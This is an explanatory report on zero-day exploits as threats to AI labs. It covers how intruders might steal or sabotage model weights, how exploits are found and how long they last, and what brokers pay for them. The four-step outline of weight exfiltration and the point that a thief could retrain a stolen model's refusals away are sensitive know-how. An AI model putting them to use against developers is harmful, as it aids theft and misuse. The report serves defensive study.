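# Zero-day exploits and malicious code as threats to AI training and hosting systems

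## Zero-days, malicious code and the systems that hold AI models

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system was meant to prevent. It is a zero-day if an attacker holds or uses it before the product's maker has published a fix. Malicious code is any program or instruction that someone places in a system to act against its owner. Attackers can use a zero-day to get malicious code onto a machine, but they can also use a stolen password or a doctored software update. Any organisation with computers faces these problems, but companies that train large AI models have a particular reason to worry, because a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars produces a set of files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model.

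### The vocabulary of a break-in

The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, illustrates most of the terms. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, recounts it in a study of how attackers might steal AI models. The attackers began with an employee's personal computer, which ran a media program with a vulnerability. They used an exploit, which is code or a technique that takes advantage of such a flaw. This gave them remote code execution, meaning that they could run programs of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. They then installed a keylogger, malicious code that records what a person types, and used it to capture the employee's password, which gave them access to sensitive LastPass material. Copying such material out is called exfiltration, which OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) describes as "unauthorized transfer of information from a system".

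The attack in that story used a known flaw, not a zero-day. The maker of the media program had published a patch, a software update that repairs a flaw, more than two years earlier, but the employee's computer did not have it. Security staff call a publicly known flaw an n-day. N-days can stay useful to attackers for a long time. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware were still using flaws from 2010–2012. Known flaws usually get an entry in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which the US standards institute, NIST, describes in its *vulnerability* glossary entry as a common means of listing them.

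The same flaw can be a zero-day first and an n-day later. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption software OpenSSL, became public in 2014. Attackers had reportedly been using it for months before then, and many systems stayed vulnerable long after a patch existed.

Definitions differ on whether a flaw that is known but still unpatched counts as a zero-day. NIST's *zero day attack* entry covers only flaws that were "previously unknown", and RAND puts known but unpatched flaws in a separate class. Counting both as zero-days makes sense for a defender who wants to know whether there is an update to install. The distinction can still be useful, because a defender who has heard of a flaw can switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks on it. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, counting only those Google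 tracked.

A single flaw rarely gives an attacker all the access they need. Some flaws let an outsider run code immediately, but others only expose a file or only work for someone who has already logged in. Attackers therefore combine exploits into an exploit chain, where each exploit provides the access needed for the next. Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against the iPhones of staff at the security company Kaspersky, used four zero-days. A common step in a chain is privilege escalation, which turns limited access into wider access. Attackers can also do this without an exploit. Intruders at the Sands casino company broke into a poorly protected test server, extracted a senior engineer's login details from it and used them to compromise the rest of the network.

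Malicious code can also arrive in software from a trusted supplier, which is known as a supply-chain attack. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who worked on the RAND study, describes the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019. The attackers hid a backdoor (a concealed way in) in the company's software updates, and 18,000 organisations installed it. They then picked more than 200 of these for further malware, which copied out emails, documents and certificates.

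### Where a model sits

Developing and running a large model involves several kinds of machine. Staff write and launch training code from laptops. Repositories store that code and the outside packages it relies on, and automated pipelines build it and install it on servers. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists the parts of the setup OpenAI described in 2024: an identity service that checks who is logging in, a store for passwords and keys, a cluster that runs research jobs, and pipelines in which more than one person must approve a change to the infrastructure. Few of these systems need to contain a model, but an attacker who controls any of them may be able to reach the machines that do.

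Training takes place on clusters, large groups of servers fitted with accelerators (the chips, mostly GPUs, that do the arithmetic). Their design draws heavily on supercomputers, so NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) starts its threat analysis from high-performance computing. During a run, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Old checkpoints can remain in storage after the run, as can copies that a researcher meant to keep only briefly. RAND points out that these copies may go unguarded because nobody knows they exist. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on protecting AI data centres from states, adds that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, a practice she expected to fade.

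A finished model moves to inference servers, which run it to answer users' requests. *CloakLM* (2026) treats this stage as especially exposed. Training tends to happen on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, whereas inference is spread across rented accelerators, shared data centres and many locations. The weights also stay the same across millions of requests, so an attacker has time to steal them slowly. Training carries its own risk from stray checkpoints, so a developer has to protect both stages.

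Such servers usually have another small computer, the baseboard management controller, that runs beneath the operating system. Administrators use it to switch a server on or off, monitor its temperature and update its firmware (the software built into hardware) remotely, even when the main system is down. Ordinary security tools run on the main system and detect little of what happens below it. An intruder in the controller may also keep access after the operating system is completely reinstalled, according to InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026).

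NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* shows how much an attacker can do after taking control of this chip. The company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used firmware package and built nine working exploits. From the controller, they opened a command line on the server's main operating system without any user's password. They reported the flaws to the firmware's vendor so that it could issue patches. Older flaws may be just as useful to an intruder. Techzine's *Old IPMI vulnerability affects over 24,000 servers* reports that in July 2026 researchers at the security firm Lava found more than 24,000 controllers on the open internet that expose enough login data for an outsider to crack passwords offline. The flaw, CVE-2013-4786, has been catalogued since 2013.

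### How large the weights are

The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* quotes OpenAI's description of weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". Their size is roughly the number of parameters (the individual numbers) times the storage each one takes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, the larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion parameters. About 114.7 billion of them use a compact format of 4.25 bits each, which comes to 61 billion bytes. If the other 2.1 billion take two bytes each, the total is about 65 billion bytes, or 60.7 GiB. This is close to the 60.8 GiB that OpenAI lists, and it fits on one 80 GB GPU.

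Leading models are much bigger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released for download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as 1.56 terabytes. In Moonshot's own tests, it performed close to the best closed models of that summer, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. A terabyte or more is therefore a reasonable guess for those closed models too, though models with similar abilities can differ in size.

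No ordinary accelerator holds that much. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) divides Kimi K3 evenly over 32 accelerators, with 48.75 GB on each. A running model is therefore split across the memory of many chips, while complete copies are kept in storage for loading. Encryption protects the stored copies, but the chips ordinarily need decrypted weights to compute. OpenAI's 2024 proposals included keeping weights encrypted until they reach the GPU, which would leave them readable in far fewer places.

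### Theft, tampering and disruption

Security specialists sort harms by the property that the victim loses. Theft of weights is a loss of confidentiality, which CISA's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary, defines as keeping information from people without authorisation. Tampering with the training data, the training code or the finished weights is a loss of integrity, and the model then behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Disruption, such as wiping storage, halting a training run or taking the inference servers offline, is a loss of availability. RAND cites an estimate that NotPetya, malicious code that destroyed data at many organisations, caused more than $10 billion in damage.

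Public analysis focuses more on theft than on sabotage. RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft or copying of weights, so its judgements about which attacks are feasible don't show how likely sabotage is. Thiergart argues that sabotage will matter more as rival countries catch up with each other, because a state that already has an equally good model gains little by stealing another but may gain a lot by slowing its competitor down. She also worries about subtle sabotage that only makes a model underperform, so that its developer spends months and computing power looking for the cause. Her argument is a forecast based on incentives, and she cites no case of such sabotage against an AI developer.

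Theft differs from the other two because the developer cannot undo it. A company can restore a damaged model from a clean backup or bring a server back online, but it cannot recall a stolen copy. Most of its safeguards also stop working on that copy. Some operate through the company's own service, where it monitors requests and can close the account of a user who asks for help with a weapon. A thief who runs the weights on private machines bypasses that service. Other safeguards come from training the model to refuse certain requests. Further training can remove those refusals, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) raises the prospect of a thief doing this and passing the unrestricted model on.

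Running the stolen model takes some equipment, though far less than training it. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) reports that an 800-billion-parameter model runs on four desktop computers that together cost roughly $38,000. A single user who can tolerate slow output needs even less. *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) describes Kimi K3 running on one Apple machine with 128 GB of memory, which reads most of the weights from disk as it needs them. Each token (a word or part of a word) took 4.14 seconds to produce, and improved software cut that to 1.87 seconds. A thief who wanted to serve thousands of users would still need a data centre.

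Rodriguez suggested to Nevo that newer models would soon overtake a stolen one, and Nevo agreed that this matters if the worry is competition between countries. It matters much less if the worry is abuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one comes out.

It is uncertain whether anyone has yet stolen a leading model in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though a careful thief would leave little evidence. RAND cites press reports about Meta and Mistral and counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two statements are compatible if a leak by someone who already had the files does not count as theft.

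### One intrusion from start to finish

Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris how outsiders might steal model weights. Real attacks vary widely, but his outline has four steps, and a zero-day is one of several options at each step.

The attack starts when an employee opens a message or visits a website that runs the attacker's code on the employee's computer. Browsers and email programs are designed partly to prevent this, so the attacker needs a flaw in one of them. An n-day works only if the computer is missing updates, but a zero-day works even if it is fully updated. The attacker can also do without a flaw by tricking the employee into giving up a password. The person who broke into Uber in 2022 deceived staff to get in and to pass the company's second login check, then used the stolen access to run code on more machines.

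The attacker moves from the first computer to the company's servers, a stage known as lateral movement. A zero-day in server software would allow this, and a management controller with a weak password might too. Often the first computer already holds the credentials the attacker needs. NotPetya, for example, spread by extracting passwords from a computer's memory and trying them on others.

The attacker then has to reach the weights. If an ordinary staff account can read the whole file, the attacker needs only that account's password, and may not need even a password to copy a forgotten checkpoint. Zero-days matter more where the developer has encrypted the weights or put them behind an interface that lets staff use the model without copying it, because the attacker must then break the protection itself or find someone with emergency access. RAND's experts were particularly worried about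 emergency accounts, which can bypass every layer of protection at once and sometimes belong to legal or administrative staff with little technical training.

The last step is to copy the files out. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, they can leave over the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage the servers, or a covert channel. This step may not need an exploit if the compromised account is allowed to send data outside. An attacker might instead use a zero-day to blind the monitoring software. Large files are slow to copy, which is why limits on outgoing traffic appeal to defenders. Sending 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but two weeks at ten megabits per second.

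A company with careless passwords may lose its model to an attacker who has no zero-days. Better password security and prompt patching block the easier attacks but not those that use zero-days, so how much they help depends on how many zero-days the attacker has. Several layers of defence may stop an attacker with two, but RAND doubts they would stop one with fifty. It associates a supply that large with capable states, the highest of its five grades of attacker.

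## How zero-days are found and how long they last: evidence from exploit collections

An attacker who wants fifty zero-days has to find or buy them, and then hope that nobody else discovers the same flaws. The best public evidence on how zero-days are found and how long they last comes from the files of one group that develops exploits for clients, including governments. Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed those files and interviewed other people in the trade for the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*.

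### How people look for flaws

Someone who has a program's source code can read it for mistakes, such as a missing check on the length of an input, or two operations that can go wrong if they happen in an unexpected order. This can take days, weeks or sometimes months. Some research groups take pride in never using automated tools because they think close reading leads them to flaws that their competitors miss.

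Companies often sell software without its source code, so researchers reverse engineer it, working out what it does from its machine instructions or by watching it run. Withholding source code doesn't seem to deter skilled attackers, since 123 of the 207 exploits in the collection worked against closed-source products.

Fuzzing is more automatic. A tool feeds a program large amounts of malformed input and records what makes it crash. Setting up the tool takes most of the time, but a crash may then appear within seconds. Fuzzing works best on newer, simpler programs, such as those that only read images or music files, and it mostly finds flaws near the surface. In one test that Ablon and Bogart cite, fuzzers found fewer than 2% of the flaws that researchers had planted in a program.

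Researchers can also find flaws by comparing a program before and after a patch, because the instructions that changed often point to the flaw. This normally yields an n-day, but it can yield a zero-day if the patch was incomplete or the programmers made the same mistake elsewhere.

A published warning about one flaw may be enough to start a search for variants of it. Twenty-four exploits in the collection used flaws that were very close in the code to flaws that others had made public. Nine of the 24 were still secret in March 2016, although the software makers had already patched the neighbouring code. Publicity can also make a whole class of flaws less attractive to exploit. After news that attackers had used a flaw in font handling, so many people searched for similar ones that some researchers stopped considering them worth exploiting.

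### From a crash to a reliable exploit

Most bugs are of no use to an attacker. The researchers Ablon and Bogart interviewed gave estimates of the share of crashes that lead to a usable flaw, which ranged from under 1% to half, depending partly on how they searched. A researcher traces a crash to its cause and then finds a way to trigger the crash every time. The result is a proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack is possible. People who report flaws to software makers for a reward usually stop there, but a government customer expects an exploit that works on many versions and configurations.

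An exploit often needs more than one flaw. About half of the exploits in the collection relied on memory corruption, in which a program writes data outside the space set aside for it. Many systems now place code and data at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker may need another flaw that reveals those addresses. If someone publishes either flaw, the exploit may stop working until its owner finds a replacement.

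Some flaws go unused for months or years because exploit developers have no useful way to reach them yet. A "blocker bug", for example, crashes the program before the valuable flaw can be triggered. Some developers have considered reporting such a bug to the software's maker so that the official fix would let them reach the valuable flaw.

Once a researcher had found a promising flaw, building the exploit took a median of 22 days. The group finished 71% of its exploits within 31 days and nearly a third within a week, though the slowest took 955 days. These figures exclude the search for the flaw, which interviewees estimated took about a month on average, but include any time when a developer had set the exploit aside. Some developers test an exploit about 1,000 times on each software configuration, and it may still fail on a busy network that behaves differently from the laboratory.

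This work depended on a few skilled people. Three of the group's researchers produced 92 exploits between them, while several others produced only one each. Another team said each of its researchers delivered about four finished exploits a year.

### What the RAND collection contained

Ablon and Bogart called the group BUSBY to conceal its identity. They treated its stock of exploits as a rough stand-in for what a capable state might hold, because some of its researchers had worked for governments and governments used many of its products. The files covered 2002 to 2016 and described 207 exploits, not counting another 20 to 30 that BUSBY withheld because of current operations. Of the 207, 55 were for Microsoft products and 39 were for Linux.

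For each exploit, three analysts searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and other public sources for any sign that someone else had found the flaw. They called a flaw "alive" if it was not publicly known and "dead" if it was, but many cases needed finer categories.

| Status | Meaning | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Living | No public record, in a product that its maker still maintains | 66 |
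| Immortal | No public record, in a product that its maker has abandoned | 13 |
| Security patch | An outsider found the flaw, and an advisory or patch followed | 69 |
| Publicly shared | An outsider described the flaw, but no advisory followed | 6 |
| Killed by BUSBY | The group published the flaw itself | 8 |
| Code refactor | A rewrite removed the flaw from newer versions, apparently by accident | 21 |
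| Uncertain | The analysts could not settle its status | 24 |

Seventy-nine of the flaws were alive, counting both the living and the immortal ones, and 83 were dead. The remaining 45 fit neither label well. For instance, a flaw removed in a rewrite of the software can still be exploited on systems running the old version, and some industrial systems run old versions for years.

To estimate how long flaws last, Ablon and Bogart used the 127 that had a known discovery date and were either still secret or had been discovered by outsiders. Outsiders had made 63 of these public by March 2016. The other 64 were still secret, so their full life spans were unknown. To account for this, Ablon and Bogart used the statistical methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

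RAND's 2017 study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* estimated that a flaw stays secret for an average of 6.9 years after it is privately discovered, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of flaws became public within about 18 months, while another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. The average relies on extrapolation, because few flaws in the data were old enough to show how long the longest-lived ones stay secret.

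Nothing about a flaw reliably predicted how long it would last. Flaws lasted an estimated 6.5 years in open-source software and 6.9 years in closed-source software, a negligible difference. Linux flaws seemed to last longer than Windows flaws (8.6 years versus 6.4), but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

### How many of fifty exploits remain

An average life of 6.9 years gives a rough estimate of how quickly a stock of exploits shrinks. Suppose an attacker holds 50 exploits and adds none, and each exploit faces the same risk of discovery every year. The number left after *t* years is then 50 × e^(−*t*/6.9), which is about 43 after one year and 24 after five. Across the confidence interval for the average life, the five-year figure ranges from 20 to 28.

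Assuming a constant risk of disclosure works fairly well over five years but overestimates how many exploits survive the first. In the records, about 21% of flaws became public in their first year, compared with the 13% or 14% that the formula predicts. After that, roughly a tenth of the remaining flaws became public each year. At these rates, an attacker with 50 newly found exploits would have about 40 left after one year and 25 after five.

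The formula also treats each flaw as independent of the others. In practice, people who hear of one flaw rush to search the same part of the code for others, and a new operating system protection can disable many exploits at once. An attacker whose 50 exploits all target similar software could lose many of them in a month.

An exploit can stop working even if its flaw stays secret. The life-span estimate counts only flaws that outsiders made public and leaves out the 21 that code rewrites removed, yet researchers told Ablon and Bogart that ordinary code changes ended more of their exploits than rediscovery did. The attacker would therefore probably have fewer than 43 working exploits after a year against fully updated software, but might have more against a target that neglects patching.

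### How often two people find the same flaw

The chance of rediscovery matters to governments that keep flaws secret. The more often others find the same flaws, the more a government's secrecy exposes its own citizens to attack.

Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find and publish under 1% of a stock of zero-days in a typical 90-day period, about 5.8% in a typical year, and about 40% over the full 14 years. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, reached a higher number than the 5.8% annual estimate by counting how often two separate parties reported the same serious flaw to a software maker. Of 2,679 records, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, where it had already reached about 20% three months after the first report.

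These numbers come from a revised version of the paper by Herr and colleagues. The original relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug tracker, but some of those marked bugs that Google's own testing system, or a single person, had reported twice. Removing the false duplicates and rechecking the Firefox data lowered the rediscovery rate for each browser by about three percentage points. Herr and colleagues also withdrew an estimate from the July 2017 version that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. That estimate depended on the size of the government's secret stock, which outsiders could only guess.

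Most of the remaining disagreement comes from what each team counted. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people chose to report, in popular products whose makers pay for reports. Many hunters search the same code in these products, often with the same fuzzing tools, so duplicates are likely. BUSBY's researchers looked for flaws that could support a reliable attack, and they had good reason to avoid code that everyone else was searching. Less severe flaws also seem to be rediscovered more often. At Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, hunters rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one level down.

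The reporting data can also undercount rediscovery. Once a patch is out, few people bother to report the same flaw again, and criminals never report the flaws they find. Even when two people report the same flaw, the records can omit one of them. OpenSSL's rediscovery rate was only 3.5% (two duplicates in 57 records), but its records list just one of the two teams that independently found Heartbleed within days of each other.

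Part of the gap arises because the 5.8% figure describes a mixed stock that includes old flaws, abandoned products and entries of uncertain status. For a newly found flaw in a maintained product, Ablon and Bogart's survival table implies a 21% chance of publication within a year, close to the Android rate. The two studies' findings therefore differ less than their headline figures do, and 5.8% is too low an estimate for someone deciding whether to keep a new flaw secret.

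Neither team could measure how often two secret collections contain the same flaw, which is what a government most wants to know about its rivals' collections. The overlap would be higher if states look for the same kinds of flaw in the same products, and lower if they stop searching a product once they have a few ways to break into it.

### How EternalBlue got out

Secret exploits can also become public through theft. The US National Security Agency (NSA) held an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit along with other NSA tools. Attackers used it in the WannaCry ransomware in May and in NotPetya in June, when it was already an n-day.

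*Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) uses the two attacks to illustrate the danger of keeping flaws secret, because others can exploit the same flaws for as long as they go unpatched. EternalBlue supports that argument but provides little evidence about rediscovery. The leak gave the people behind WannaCry a finished exploit, so they did not need to find the flaw or spend 22 days building one.

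The leak does provide a little evidence about rediscovery. Herr and colleagues note that others had used one of five serious flaws in it before the leak, and that the software's maker had patched it. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but they advise scepticism, since nobody outside the NSA knows how large its full stock was or whether these five were typical. Leaks may also be hard for sellers to notice. None of the researchers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart thought that a leak or a customer's attack had exposed one of their flaws, but customers rarely tell them how they use an exploit.

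### Life spans in different kinds of software

A later RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, examined whether flaws last longer in some types of software than in others. It used 233 publicly known flaws from 2014 to 2022, most of them from Google's list of zero-days that attackers had used. It measured the time from the last major release before a flaw's discovery to the release of its patch.

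| Type of software | Flaws | Median (days) | Mean (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business networks and mail servers | 10 | 510 | 1,115 |
| Home routers and connected devices | 8 | 1,169 | 1,078 |
| Business security products | 9 | 179 | 516 |
| Industrial control systems | 8 | 167 | 268 |
| Desktop operating systems | 60 | 82 | 165 |
| Phones | 20 | 91 | 132 |
| Desktop programs and browsers | 98 | 63 | 126 |

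Even the longest of these averages is about three years, less than half of BUSBY's 6.9, but the gap does not mean that flaws had begun to disappear faster. Tierney and colleagues rarely knew when a programmer had introduced a flaw, so they counted from the last major release instead. A flaw that had survived five major releases would count only from the fifth. Their data also contain only flaws that someone had caught and patched, whereas half of the flaws behind the 6.9-year estimate were still secret.

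The comparison between types is more useful, though it rests on few cases. Flaws in network equipment and servers lasted significantly longer than those in almost every other category. Four flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server account for much of the large gap between the average and the lower median for business systems. Still, a company that trains AI models depends on a lot of this equipment and may update it more slowly than staff laptops.

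### Limits of a collection that ended in 2016

BUSBY's stock reflects what one group's customers wanted before 2016. Its exploits targeted products such as Windows, Linux and web software, and Ablon and Bogart give no separate figures for GPU drivers, inference servers or management controllers. The Linux estimate may be the closest guide for an AI cluster, but its confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 14.1 years. BUSBY also withheld exploits it considered too sensitive to share, and including them could have changed the results.

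In these data, "alive" means only that analysts found no public trace of a flaw in a search of 30 to 45 minutes. Another government could have held the same flaw for years without leaving such a trace.

The biggest change since then is that AI models now also find flaws, which could affect both how fast exploits become public and how fast attackers replace them. At BUSBY's average rate of loss, keeping a stock of 50 takes about seven new exploits a year, which two researchers could supply if each finished four. If the rate of loss doubled, an attacker who started with 50 and added none would have only 12 left after five years, but one who added about 15 a year would still have 50. Shorter lives for individual flaws would therefore hurt an attacker only if replacements did not become easier to find at the same pace.

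## How zero-days are bought and hoarded: evidence from prices, court cases and laws

Attackers who cannot find enough zero-days can buy them, and governments often do so even when they have their own researchers. Most sales are secret, so the public evidence consists of advertised prices, leaked company records, a few court cases and interviews with people in the trade. This evidence shows how the market works more clearly than it shows what an exploit costs.

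### From finder to buyer

A researcher who wants a flaw fixed can report it to the software's maker, and many makers pay a reward called a bug bounty. Google paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026). The security company Trend Micro runs the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws in many companies' products, reports them to the makers, and publishes no technical details until a patch is out.

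Brokers usually pay more because their customers want the flaw to stay secret. They buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mainly to governments. Two brokers that advertise openly are Crowdfense, in the United Arab Emirates, and Operation Zero, in Russia.

Governments also buy through contractors. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, describes how large American defence companies win government contracts and pass some of the work to small research firms. Some customers pay a flat yearly fee for everything a firm finds. Around 2011, the American company Endgame charged $2.5 million a year for 25 zero-days, or $100,000 each.

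Spyware companies sell a finished surveillance product to police forces and intelligence agencies that lack the skill to use an exploit on its own. These companies account for a large share of the zero-day attacks that Google detects. A leaked 2016 price list from the Israeli company NSO Group listed an installation fee of $500,000, plus $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones or Android phones. The company could use the same exploits for many customers.

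Criminals trade on underground forums. They cannot go to court to enforce a deal, so the forums make and police their own rules, as the Atlantic Council's *A primer on the proliferation of offensive cyber capabilities* (2021) explains. Some forums let anyone in, while others admit only people whom a trusted member has invited.

Prices from different routes are hard to compare because buyers are paying for different things. *What Is a Bug Worth?* distinguishes between a defect, a working exploit, a complete exploit chain and access to a target's data. A bounty may buy only knowledge of a defect, whereas the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for access to one email account.

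### Exclusivity, staged payment and trust

Buyers often want exclusivity, a promise that the seller will not offer the exploit to anyone else. Each additional user makes it more likely that someone will notice the exploit and that the software's maker will patch the flaw. Records leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, give some idea of what exclusivity cost. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of published figures, lists three non-exclusive exploits for the Flash browser plug-in at $39,000 to $45,000 each. Hacking Team paid $80,500 for an exclusive exploit for Adobe Reader, though part of the difference may be due to the exploits targeting different software.

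Staged payment protects a buyer if the flaw becomes public soon after the sale. Hacking Team paid for the $45,000 Flash exploit in three monthly installments of $22,500, $11,250 and $11,250. If Adobe had patched the flaw in the first month, the company could have withheld the remaining $22,500. The seller takes a risk too, because a buyer who already has the exploit can claim that it failed and stop paying.

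Buyers and sellers of zero-days cannot easily check each other's honesty. A researcher who explains a flaw before the sale risks the buyer taking the information without paying, while a buyer who pays first may get something useless. In a criminal listing from May 2026, for example, the seller wanted $200,000 for a supposed zero-day in Microsoft's Exchange mail server, but the advertisement cited flaws that Microsoft had patched in 2021, according to Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026). Some governments have an outside company test an exploit before they buy it. This reassures the buyer but exposes the seller to theft if the tester is a competitor.

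Rediscovery makes it even harder for buyers to trust sellers. If an exclusive exploit turns up elsewhere, the buyer cannot tell whether another researcher found the same flaw or the seller broke the agreement. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure that an exploit is theirs alone. In one case, Chinese hackers used a flaw linked to the NSA's tools before those tools leaked in 2017. They may have found the flaw themselves or copied the attack after catching the NSA using it.

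Many researchers do not know any government buyers, so they sell through middlemen. Brokers have described commissions of about 15% to 17%, but a former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who did not know the going rate might sell a flaw for $100,000 and the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million. Even to reach $750,000, the flaw would have to pass through at least eleven brokers, each keeping 17% of their sale price. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from middlemen who buy cheaply and resell at whatever price they can get, or who do further work on the exploit.

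Even government buyers can value the same exploit very differently. Charlie Miller, an American security researcher, reported in 2007 that one US agency had offered him $10,000 for a Linux exploit. Another offered $80,000 if it worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 after dropping that condition.

### Advertised prices by target

Crowdfense's 2024 price list covers many kinds of server software, and TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* reproduces Crowdfense's prices from early 2026. The table compares some of these prices with the prizes the Zero Day Initiative offered in May 2026 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest where researchers demonstrate exploits and the organisers then report them to the vendors. Every figure is an offer, not a recorded sale. A dash means there is no published price for that target.

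| Target | Crowdfense, 2024 list | Pwn2Own, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, full chain needing no action by the user | $5–7 million | – |
| Android phone, full chain needing no action by the user | $5 million | – |
| Chrome browser on a desktop computer | $1.5 million | up to $175,000 |
| Apache or Microsoft IIS web server | $500,000 | – |
| VMware ESXi, escape from a virtual machine | $500,000 | $150,000 |
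| Microsoft Hyper-V, escape from a virtual machine | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Microsoft Exchange mail server | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet network equipment | $100,000 | – |
| Linux, privilege escalation | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Docker Engine or containerd, escape from a container | – | $60,000 |
| Ollama, LiteLLM, LM Studio or Llama.cpp | – | $40,000 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit or Dynamo | – | $40,000 |
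| Claude Code or Codex | – | $40,000 |

Several of these products matter to companies that run AI models. Virtual machines and containers keep different programs or customers apart on a shared server, so an attacker who escapes one can take control of the whole server. Ollama and Llama.cpp run models, LiteLLM passes requests to models, and NVIDIA's Dynamo helps spread a model's work across many GPUs. Claude Code and Codex are AI agents that write software, often with access to a programmer's files.

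None of the Crowdfense prices that TrendAI gives are for AI software. This does not rule out government interest in such exploits, since the list dates from 2024 and brokers may buy privately. Crowdfense also names some products, such as Ivanti's network equipment, without publishing a price.

At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, the organisers paid $523,000 for 24 zero-days on the first day, an average of about $21,800 each (Childs, 2026). The targets included AI products. These were real payments, but for flaws that would be disclosed to the products' makers, so a secret buyer might pay much more.

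TrendAI argues that exploits for network equipment are cheap for the access they give. Brokers offer 20 to 40 times the contest prize for a phone exploit chain but only two to five times the prize for a home router exploit. TrendAI belongs to the company that sets the contest prizes, though, so these ratios partly reflect that company's choices. A low price could also mean that flaws in network equipment are easy to find, and so plentiful. Either explanation is bad for a company that relies on such equipment to protect its servers.

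Operation Zero's best-known offers are for exploits against phones and messaging apps. In 2023 it advertised up to $20 million for phone exploit chains. In March 2025 it offered up to $4 million for a full chain against Telegram, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Firm Offers $4 Million for Telegram Exploits*. SecurityWeek also reports that Operation Zero's head, Sergey Zelenyuk, has suggested that competitors pay more than their public price lists show because they have not updated the lists.

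A broker may also advertise a high price to attract researchers to a product. Zerodium, an older broker, raised its offer for a VMware ESXi escape from $100,000 to $200,000 and then to $500,000 in 2019. It said it wanted to encourage more research, according to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $500,000 for VMware ESXi, Microsoft Hyper-V Exploits*. Crowdfense offered the same amount five years later.

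Recorded sales are fewer and mostly older. The FBI paid $900,000 in 2016 for a way into one model of iPhone. Hacking Team bargained the price of a Windows privilege escalation exploit down from $150,000 to $95,000. The compilation that lists these sales also claims, without giving a source, that brokers usually pay 30–70% of their advertised maximum.

### The Trenchant case

One of the few recent sales with official figures involved stolen exploit components. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, an exploit maker owned by the US defence contractor L3Harris. In October 2025, he pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets. From about 2022 to 2025, he used his access to the company's secure network to steal eight components and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Trenchant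 had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies.

A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026 and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods. The federal prosecutor for Washington says in the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* that Williams sold the components for "up to $4 million" in cryptocurrency. Williams admitted that his actions had cost his employer $35 million.

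These figures suggest a price between $162,500 and $500,000 per component. Operation Zero's $20 million offer was for complete phone chains, whereas Williams sold components. The compilation of historical prices is therefore misleading when it compares the lower figure with that offer as evidence that brokers pay far less than they advertise. Williams's contracts also promised further payments for support after the initial sale.

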